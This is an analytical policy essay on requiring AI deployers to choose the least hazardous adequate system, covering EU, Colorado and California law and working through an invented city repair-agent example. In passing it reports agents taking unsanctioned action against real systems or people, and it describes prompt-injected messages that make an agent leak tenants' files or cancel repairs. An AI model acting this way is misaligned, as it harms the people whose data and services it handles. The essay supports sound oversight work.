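The rule assumes a deployer can rank systems from least to most capable, but the order can change with the task. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), models had to find the smallest set of facts that could explain a decision. The older, smaller Haiku 4.5 got 58% exactly right and Sonnet 5 got 50%, a gap that could be due to chance. Sonnet lost many points because, in 55 of 120 attempts, it twice answered in prose instead of the required format. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised Haiku's score to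 75%.

A model can also match another on useful tasks while being weaker at dangerous ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the model's system card, describes Opus 5 as comparable to the more expensive Fable 5 on many practical tasks but weaker at cyberattacks, partly because Anthropic avoided some of the relevant training. A deployer could therefore list the abilities that would be dangerous with the access it plans to give and, among the models that pass its test, choose the one weakest in those abilities. This is harder than choosing the smallest model, and it depends on developers publishing results for those abilities.

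### One general model or many narrow ones

A police force with a dozen narrow tools needs a dozen sets of training data and people who can maintain the tools. It could instead write a dozen prompts for one general-purpose model. Relins and Birks count the difficulty of building narrow tools as an advantage because it slows deployment. But a force that can barely afford to build a tool may neglect it, and an outdated classifier could be worse than a well-maintained general-purpose model.

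On the other hand, if all 12 uses depend on one model, they may share its flaws, and the force has to retest all of them whenever the model changes. Even small changes can matter. In *AgentFloor*, turning off reasoning, the working-out a model does before it answers, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on one level of task by 12 percentage points and lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount. Willison notes that users can't turn off reasoning in Haiku 5.5. Several forces could reduce the cost of narrow tools by sharing them, since the forces do many of the same tasks.

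### When the least capable option changes

Any choice under the rule can soon be out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, from October 2025, describes a small model that was about as good at coding as a leading model from five months earlier, at a third of the cost. A year later, Haiku 5.5 was far better at office work and cost a tenth as much for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

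A rule that told deployers to use a "small" model would allow more dangerous abilities every year as small models improve. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 already outperforms the mid-sized Sonnet 5 on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. A deployer should keep its specification and its test, and repeat the comparison when it renews a contract or its supplier replaces the model. It shouldn't have to switch every time a slightly less capable system passes, because switching can also cause errors.

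## Who should carry the duty: developers or deployers?

Neither developers nor deployers can carry out a full safer-alternatives analysis alone, because each has only part of the information needed to choose the least capable system that is good enough. The developer of a general-purpose model knows which smaller or more restricted versions exist and which others it could make. The deployer knows the task, the people it affects and how staff would do the job without AI.

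A company that builds a narrow system, such as a program to sort a housing association's repair requests, has to learn what the requests look like and which ones are urgent. With a general-purpose model, the association can write a prompt without speaking to the developer. Relins and Birks argue that safety checks then stop being part of building the tool and become an optional extra. A law could make the checks compulsory, but it would have to specify who must do them.

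### What the EU requires of each

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, some of them in banking and insurance, and safety components in certain regulated products. The association's repairs agent probably isn't high-risk, but software that ranks applicants for social housing could well be.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, from its online edition of the Act, requires the developer of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must then deal with them in this order:

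1. Eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible".
2. Where appropriate, add controls for risks that it can't eliminate.
3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

This is close to the chemical engineers' order of preference. The feasibility clause also looks stricter than New Jersey's, because it refers to technical limits but not cost. But the first step is worded so loosely that a developer could argue that a filter built into its product is part of the design, much as New Jersey's plants counted leak detectors as inherently safer technology.

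A developer can hardly show that it has reduced a risk as far as feasible without considering other designs. But Article 9 doesn't require the developer to record those designs or to look beyond its own product. The developer must test its system against metrics and thresholds it sets in advance, not against another system. The developer of the ranking software could therefore comply without asking whether a simple points table would be enough.

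The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system poses a serious risk must stop using it and tell the developer and the regulator. None of these duties involves considering alternatives. The closest is a rule for police who use facial recognition or similar tools on recordings to find a suspect. They must limit each use to what is "strictly necessary" for investigating a specific offence.

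Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain users in banking and insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* names housing as one area where private organisations may provide such services, so it could apply to the housing association's ranking software. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment has six parts:

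- how the deployer will use the system in its work
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

All six parts assume that the deployer will use the system. A US environmental study, by contrast, must include the option of doing nothing. The deployer can refer to its data-protection assessment, which covers whether a method is necessary, but only with regard to personal data.

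None of the three articles explicitly requires a comparison with alternatives, but a national government might be able to add that requirement. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, and that national authorities can demand closer scrutiny before a public body deploys a system. Developers' duties, by contrast, are meant to be the same throughout the EU. If that is right, a member state could more easily impose a safer-alternatives duty on public-sector deployers than on developers.

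### When a deployer becomes a provider

The line between developer and deployer can move. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk

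The last of these matters most for general-purpose AI. If the housing association used an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants for flats, the association could become responsible for reducing risks by design, even though it can't redesign the underlying model.

The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a developer that never wanted its chatbot to allocate housing, but it leaves a deployer that ignores the restriction with the full set of duties and little of the information it needs to meet them.

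Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, on information and technical access. It is unclear how much this would help the association if the chatbot's developer had ruled out high-risk uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, is preparing guidelines on how responsibilities divide between suppliers and users.

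### Postponed rules and rules already in force

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products, because standards and national authorities weren't ready. So there is no record yet of how developers respond to Article 9's preference for design.

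The same law confirms a grace period for older products. A developer that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling that type unless it significantly changes the design. As with old chemical plants, this gives the developer a reason not to redesign, even if the new design would be safer.

The Act's duties on general-purpose models already apply. A developer must document its model and give information to companies that build systems on it. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties don't include a comparison with less capable models, and the documentation isn't intended for organisations that only use a finished product.

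Even so, the EU demands more of model developers than most places do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no developer at the technical frontier. Of these, only the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. In the others, binding duties mostly fall on deployers, buyers and online platforms.

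### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care.

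Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to tell deployers what a tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, what its known limits are and when not to use it. Developers must also announce significant updates. Deployers must tell people that they use the tool, explain its role within 30 days if a decision goes against someone, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

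Colorado's earlier law would have required deployers to carry out annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops them, along with a general duty of care. Those assessments would have been the most natural place for a comparison of alternatives. The new law also excludes routine scheduling and customer-service triage, so it probably wouldn't apply to the repairs agent.

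The state's attorney general published draft rules in October 2026, but the details are not yet settled. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks for at least 12 months to comply because the final rules will come out shortly before the law takes effect.

California's rules on automated decisions also start on January 1, 2027, and they come closer to a safer-alternatives duty. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business must either let people opt out and have their case decided by another process, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A business that offers the opt-out must keep an alternative running. It could compare the two processes on real cases, although people who opt out may differ from those who don't. But the business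 can choose the appeal instead, and the rules cover only systems that make decisions without real human involvement.

### Arguments for putting the duty on developers

Developers can see hazards that deployers can't. Schwab and colleagues point out that training fixes a model's abilities and every system built on the model inherits them, but they may not be visible in any one application. Specialist testing can reveal them. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in ten test runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A housing association that tried an agent on old repair emails would probably not discover such behaviour.

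Developers can also change the model, and there are far fewer developers than deployers to inspect. Contra Costa County's few engineers struggled to inspect its plants properly, and a regulator responsible for every organisation that uses a chatbot would have a much harder job.

Deployers would also waste time repeating each other's tests if each started from nothing. If 5,000 dental clinics each spent 40 hours testing the same four models, together they would spend 200,000 hours. If the developers spent 1,000 hours between them producing comparable results, and each clinic then needed only five hours to test its own task, the total would be 26,000 hours.

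The main objection to giving developers the duty is that they want to sell their own products. A developer may recommend a smaller model of its own, but it has little reason to recommend a competitor's model or a web form. It also doesn't know how each customer will use the model. If it had to justify a general-purpose model for every possible use, it would have the same problem as the overly broad chromium trioxide application in the EU, on a much larger scale.

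### Arguments for putting it on deployers

The deployer decides whether to use AI at all and controls much of what makes a system dangerous in practice, such as whether an agent can open tenants' files or send email without approval. These are often the easiest things to change, and the deployer can change most of them without the developer's help.

Deployers are also easier for most governments to reach. Schwab and colleagues note that countries without a leading developer must govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can't license or tax. Such a country can still inspect the local hospitals and banks that use those models.

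But many deployers are small. According to the European Parliament and Council, most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and most of those are small or very small. A clinic with six staff can't run a serious study of AI models. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. But the National Law Review reports that Colorado's new law has dropped its exemption for small businesses, and Zweifel-Keegan adds that it covers non-profits.

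An exemption based only on size would be a poor fit for a safer-alternatives duty, because a small organisation can give an agent access to very sensitive records. Massachusetts took a better approach to toxic chemicals by offering small firms free expert advice. For AI, a trade association or public body could compare common options for a task such as booking clinic appointments, and each clinic would only have to check how its own case differed.

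### Options that only a developer can offer

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. For most coding and office work, Anthropic recommends a different model, Claude Opus 5.5.

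A deployer can analyze its options thoroughly and still have only poor ones to choose from. Suppose a laboratory that studies viruses finds that Fable blocks some of its legitimate questions. It could use Fable and do the blocked work by hand, apply for Mythos, or look for a narrow biology tool. If Mythos has looser safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity, the laboratory would also get hacking help it doesn't need. It might prefer a version with looser biology safeguards and full cybersecurity ones, but only Anthropic could offer that.

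The two versions share the same underlying model, so they differ in risk more than in hazard. Fable's safeguards are add-ons, like better valves on the same tank of chlorine. To reduce the hazard, a developer would have to offer a model that lacks the dangerous abilities. The laboratory can't remove those abilities from Fable, so it can only choose a model without them, if one exists.

This is a good reason to put some of the duty on developers. Rules could require a developer releasing a very capable model to say which less hazardous versions it considered and why it isn't offering them. The developer wouldn't need to know every customer's task to answer that.

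### What a deployer needs from the developer

The housing association can find out for itself how well two models sort its old emails. It can't easily find out how each would stand up to a skilled attacker, or what each could do if its safeguards failed. Current laws make developers share only some of what a comparison would need:

| Information or help | EU: owed to a deployer that becomes a provider | Colorado: owed to deployers of covered tools |
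|---|---|---|
| Known limitations | Yes | Yes |
| Access for testing | Yes | No |
| Notice of significant updates | Not specifically listed | Yes |
| Less capable or more restricted versions | Not specifically listed | No |
| Dangerous abilities with safeguards off | Not specifically listed | No |

The last two rows matter most for a safer-alternatives analysis. Without them, the association can learn that a model has faults but not whether another version would avoid them. It would also help to know how every version performed on the same tests, which tools the association can switch off, and how long the developer will keep a version available.

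Developers may object that this would expose trade secrets, which both laws protect. Test results reveal much less than the model's code or training data, and Anthropic already publishes many of them. A stronger objection is that detailed results on dangerous abilities could help attackers choose a model. Developers could give the sensitive figures to a regulator and publish only a broad rating.

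### When each points to the other

If the duty is split, each side may assume that the other has done the work. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by an adviser to organisations that use high-risk systems, describes deployers who think compliance is "the vendor's job". The AI Act may encourage this by sometimes letting a deployer rely on the developer's existing assessment instead of writing its own. The developer, in turn, can say that it didn't intend a particular harmful use.

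Sometimes the law doesn't clearly assign the duty to anyone. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) considers a company that retrains a general-purpose model slightly, but not enough to become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines don't say who must then make sure the modified model complies, so possibly nobody has to update its documentation.

Supervision can also be split. If one company makes both a model and the system built on it, the AI Office will usually supervise that company, while national authorities supervise its customers. An inspector visiting the housing association might find that another regulator holds the file explaining why the company offered only a very capable model.

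Colorado deals with part of the problem through liability. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that when a tool discriminates illegally, developers and deployers are liable according to their share of the fault. Neither can use a contract to escape liability for its own share, which protects a small deployer from a large supplier's standard terms. But the developer isn't liable if the deployer used the tool for something other than its intended purpose, so developers have a reason to define that purpose narrowly.

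Courts assign liability only after harm has occurred, and they can divide the fault only if they can tell who knew what. For a safer-alternatives duty, it would be simpler to give each side separate responsibilities. The developer would be responsible for the versions it offers and the accuracy of its test results. The deployer would be responsible for choosing between those versions, for the access it grants and for the decision to use AI at all. If the developer refused to supply a test result, the deployer could record the refusal and treat that version as untested. A small clinic couldn't force a large developer to supply the result, but a regulator could if it saw the same gap in hundreds of records.

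## A draft requirement for AI deployment, tested on an example

If deployers are to be responsible for deciding whether to use AI and how much access to give it, a law has to specify what they must do. Some governments already require their agencies to assess AI systems before using them, and the results suggest which parts of such a law matter most.

### What governments already ask

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to limit it. The score places each system in one of four impact levels. Departments must publish the assessment and peer review findings before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

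One question is whether the department considered a non-automated process. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows that only a department that answers yes must explain why it preferred automation. The next question is what would happen without the system. Apart from "other", every preset answer describes a bad outcome: the service would stop, slow down, cost too much, get worse or miss its targets.

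The scoring has weaknesses too. A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which on the risk questions makes the system look safer. A department with enough safeguards also gets 15% off its risk score. For example, the deduction lowers a score of 93 out of 169 (55%, Level III) to 79 (47%, Level II). Level III requires a person to make the final decision, but Level II doesn't, so a department can avoid this requirement by adding safeguards.

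Australia has a better starting point. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells officials to describe the problem without mentioning AI, and then outline non-AI alternatives, which may be "cheaper, safer or more reliable". But officials only have to outline them "briefly", not test them. The Western Australian Government words its own form less neutrally, asking applicants to consider how the AI solution "is preferable to other alternatives", which assumes that it is.

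### How well agencies comply

OMB, the White House budget office, has told US federal agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI if they can't properly reduce its risks. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the required tests, impact assessments and other measures in place. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information in the 2025 inventories, though missing information doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Some agencies later filled the gaps. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

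Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Brookings found 32 systems that agencies had downgraded between 2024 and 2025, including some that help the FBI sort threats. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision, though the earlier definition had also covered systems that "significantly influence" an outcome. Agencies also reclassified eight systems as high-impact, so they weren't only trying to avoid the requirements.

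Australian agencies must also publish statements about how they use AI. These are simpler than impact assessments, but they show what happens when nobody checks the content. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, examined 110 statements and found that 19 repeated or paraphrased the official standard without adding real information. The policy sets no consequences for agencies that break it. The ANU Cybernetic Studio's *APS AI Transparency Tracker* shows that many agencies adopted nearly all of the government's model statement. On the tracker's live page, *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, only three of 126 agencies had yet to publish a required statement, but one published statement had no original wording.

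This evidence shows that agencies can complete a form without comparing anything. It doesn't show how often an assessment led an agency to choose a different system.

### The draft duty

The draft below applies to deployers. Developers supply the test results that deployers can't produce. A deployer may reject a safer option, but it must give its reasons.

| Clause | Draft text | Failure it is meant to prevent |
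|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | A deployer must complete this analysis before using an AI system that influences decisions with a serious effect on someone's rights, safety, health, home or income. The same applies to a system that can open confidential records, or can spend money, change records or send messages without approval. | Relabelling a system to escape |
| 2. Options | The deployer must describe the problem without naming a technology. It must compare the planned system with no AI, with a narrow system or fixed rules, and with the planned system given less access. | Leaving out rivals |
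| 3. Performance | Before testing, it must set and date the minimum results an option needs, and justify them against current performance. | Rigged requirements |
| 4. Hazard | For each option, it must describe access, autonomy, capability, how easily people can reverse the system's actions, and the worst plausible outcome if the safeguards failed. | Counting safeguards as inherent safety |
| 5. Refusal | If it rejects a less hazardous option, it must give a reason based on performance, cost, risk shifting or availability, with figures or documents. | Unsupported claims of infeasibility |
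| 6. Signature | A senior manager must sign, and so must a qualified reviewer who neither designed nor sold the system. | Designers reviewing themselves |
| 7. Publication | It must publish the options, results and reasons before using the system. | Analyses nobody reads |
| 8. Checks | The regulator must examine a random sample each year and may repeat any test. | Copied answers |
| 9. Penalty | A deployer without a complete and truthful analysis must stop using the system until it has one, and is liable to a fine. | Ignored deadlines |
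| 10. Renewal | It must redo the affected parts when the model, access or purpose changes, or after a serious incident, and the whole analysis every two years. | Outdated choices |

The trigger uses the word "influences" because the American test is narrower. Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* explains that AI is high-impact under the US policy only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action. An agency can try to avoid the label by arguing that its officials also weigh other evidence, even if they hardly ever disagree with the system. The second half of the trigger depends on what a system can do, which an inspector can check in its settings. This half would leave out a simple grammar checker but include many office assistants that can open confidential files. The regulator should probably let organisations share an analysis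 if they use the same product for the same task with the same settings.

Clause 2 requires the deployer to make a fair attempt at each option. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) recommends that US agencies look for evidence specific to the planned use of an AI system's "strengths over alternative solutions". A supplier's general benchmark scores wouldn't be enough. Dating the requirements, as clause 3 requires, makes it harder for a buyer to manipulate the specification after seeing the results.

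Clause 4 needs a definition of "less hazardous". One option could count as less hazardous than another if it is safer on at least one of access, autonomy, capability and reversibility, and no worse on the rest. This definition won't rank every pair, since a narrow program that acts alone has less capability but more autonomy than a general-purpose model that waits for approval. In such cases the deployer would have to explain its choice, with no presumption in favor of either option. Safeguards would go in a separate part of the analysis and, unlike in Canada, could not lower the hazard rating.

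Each reason for refusal under clause 5 needs its own evidence:

- Performance: the test results for both options, the number of cases and the margin of error.
- Cost: the full cost of each option over the same period, including staff checks, testing and expected losses from failures.
- Risk shifting: who would face the new harm, how likely it is and how serious.
- Availability: the supplier's written refusal, or the law that rules the option out.

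The idea for the outside signature comes from the certified planners in Massachusetts. The signer needs expertise beyond computing. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports suggestions that Canadian assessments improve when legal and sector experts work on them alongside IT staff. Canadian peer reviewers examine the supporting documents as well as the assessment (Government of Canada, 2025).

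Repeating a test is the main protection against superficial reviews like the one at the Richmond refinery, because the repeated test won't match a copied answer. The penalty applies to missing or false analyses, not to unwelcome findings, so deployers have no reason to avoid looking for good alternatives.

### A city chooses a system

Imagine a city that rents out 20,000 homes and receives 60,000 repair requests a year, including 3,000 emergencies. It wants an AI agent to handle them. **All the figures in this example are invented.**

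The city defines its problem as getting each request to the right team quickly. Staff now miss 3% of emergencies and send 10% of routine requests to the wrong team, so the city sets those as the maximum error rates. It then tests each system on 1,000 past emergencies and 2,000 past routine requests.

| Option (invented figures) | Emergencies missed per year | Routine requests misdirected | Annual cost | Access | Worst plausible outcome |
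|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff sort by hand | 90 (3.0%) | 10% | $400,000 | Tenants' files | An employee overlooks a gas leak |
| Narrow classifier suggests a team | 54 (1.8%) | 8% | $310,000 | Message text | One flaw hides many similar gas leaks |
| General-purpose model suggests a team | 36 (1.2%) | 5% | $300,000 | Message text | One flaw hides many gas leaks, or a tenant's message contains instructions that mislead the model |
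| Agent books contractors and replies | 36 (1.2%) | 5% | $180,000 | Tenants' files, bookings and outgoing email | An attacker makes it send out tenants' files or cancel repairs across the city |

The agent uses the same general-purpose model as the system that only suggests a team, so their error rates are the same. Staff can correct the suggestions, but the agent acts on its own.

Suppose the law only requires the city to analyse the options and file the results. The city could then file this table and buy the agent, which meets both requirements at the lowest cost, without having to justify giving it the tenants' files.

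Under the draft duty, the city can still buy the agent but must explain why it rejected the safer options. Its reason for rejecting the model that only suggests a team is the extra $120,000 a year. But the cost figures must include expected losses. If a leak of all the files would cost the city $4 million, the break-even point is:

$120,000 ÷ $4,000,000 = 0.03

The agent therefore saves money only if its wider access adds less than three percentage points to the yearly chance of such a leak. The city probably can't show that, and the public would see the gap in its argument. The $4 million also excludes harm to tenants that the city doesn't pay for.

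A good reviewer would notice a missing option, an agent that sees only the tenant's address and phone number and can book repairs but not cancel them. This might keep most of the savings without exposing the files. The city could well choose it voluntarily once someone suggested it.

The city would also have to justify preferring any version of the general-purpose model to the narrow classifier. In the test, the classifier missed 18 emergencies and the general-purpose model missed 12. That difference could be due to chance, so the city should test more cases before using performance to justify its choice.

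Under a permission rule, the city would have to prove that no suitable alternative to the agent existed. It would fail, because the classifier and the suggestion-only model both meet the requirements. The regulator might also refuse the suggestion-only model, since the city hasn't shown that the classifier is worse. On a strict reading of the rule, the regulator could even refuse the classifier, because staff already meet the minimum standard.

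That last refusal would do harm, because staff miss 36 more emergencies a year than the classifier. Even a six-month wait for permission would mean about 18 more missed emergencies. Time-limited permission, as in the EU's chemical rules, would let the regulator reconsider later but wouldn't shorten the first wait. For a permission rule to work here, the regulator would need to compare the total harm from each option, including the existing arrangements.

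### The case for and against management-based rules

The draft is a management-based rule because the city plans and tests while the regulator checks the city's work. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare general-purpose AI to a Swiss army knife and again argue that AI is too varied for fixed technical rules.

Coglianese and Crum also find problems with the other flexible approaches. Performance standards require a regulator to know which problem to measure, but a restaurant's ordering system, for example, may seem harmless until customers ask it about allergens. If firms must disclose test results, they can game the tests, and consumers may not understand the results. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and the victim may struggle to prove who caused the harm. Coglianese and Crum conclude that management-based regulation is "arguably the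 only regulatory strategy equipped to handle" AI's variety, but that it needs audits and skilled, well-funded regulators. Without sustained attention, firms' efforts may slacken.

This argument relies mostly on experience outside AI, and it is strongest for developers, who can't foresee every use. But the city knows what it wants the system to do. Coglianese and Crum accept that performance standards may work when a general-purpose model has one narrow function. If hundreds of landlords used such systems to sort repair requests, a regulator could set a maximum rate of missed emergencies for all of them. That might protect tenants from bad sorting more reliably than hundreds of separate analyses, although it wouldn't deal with access to tenants' files.

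Another disagreement is about how detailed the rules should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", adapt better but leave firms less sure what to do and cost more to enforce. For developers of the most advanced models, the paper recommends starting mainly with principles under close oversight, building up regulators' expertise and adding more rules over time.

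Their recommendation assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that companies can handle uncertainty. The second assumption may hold for a large AI developer but not for a six-person clinic. It therefore makes sense for the rules for deployers to be firm about procedure, such as which options to compare and when to set the requirements, but to let the required performance vary with the task.

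A duty to test several options can also be more burdensome than its benefits justify. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the EU law principle of proportionality to tests of advanced models. Under this principle, a test should provide useful information about the risk, be no more burdensome than an equally informative alternative, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit.

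Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. In their example of AI-assisted hacking, a simple test gives the model direct access to the vulnerable code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so only a model that passes needs a more realistic test. The city could similarly start by reading the agent's list of permissions, which takes minutes and would reveal that the agent can send out tenants' files. If the city then removed that access, it might not need to pay for an elaborate simulated attack. But Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that how to weigh a test's information against its burden is an unsolved problem.

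### Objections

The evidence from Australia and the United States supports the complaint that such duties produce paperwork. The draft reduces the problem by requiring figures that someone can check, but a consultant could still sell every city the same table with slightly different numbers. Random retesting would catch some of this if the regulator had enough staff. The objection still partly stands, because nobody has yet shown that a duty like this improves AI deployments enough to justify the work.

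Trade secrets are easier to deal with. The draft requires disclosure of a system's test results, access and cost, but not its code. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* already allows exemptions for commercial interests and for information that would let people game a system. The city could likewise withhold the words that make the system treat a request as urgent, as long as the regulator could see them. Agencies that claim an exemption should have to say so publicly. US agencies must already publish and justify waivers from their AI safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

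A lack of expertise is a more serious obstacle. Brookings counted more than 56,000 US federal technical job listings since 2016, and just under 3% mentioned AI. A housing inspector can recognise when a model has sorted a gas leak report badly without knowing how the model works, but can't easily judge whether a supplier's security test was realistic. Outside reviewers can help, but those able to judge such tests may work for the supplier's customers or competitors. The draft doesn't solve this problem, and a larger budget would solve it only slowly.

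Options may also change faster than deployers can study them. Brookings warns that an AI pilot may be out of date before an agency can expand it. The city can keep its 3,000 old messages and run them through each new model, which should cost far less than the first analysis. This retest works for sorting messages, but new abilities can create hazards that it doesn't cover. If a supplier updates the model without telling the city, the renewal clause won't help until someone notices the change.

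The hardest objection is that the duty could move risk to uses that nobody reports. If the city delays its agent, employees may paste tenants' messages into chatbots on their own phones. Weatherall and colleagues found that Australian departments already differ on whether staff may use public AI tools for official tasks. Agencies can also officially retire a system and replace it with a feature in ordinary office software. The draft's trigger would cover that feature if it could open confidential records, but the regulator would have to know about it.

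Published records may not reveal these workarounds. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register and found that the register systematically obscures the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems depend on. A city could publish an accurate account of its approved system while its staff did much of the work with another one. Anonymous staff surveys and checks of network traffic might uncover some of this, but a chatbot on an employee's own phone would leave no trace on the city's network.
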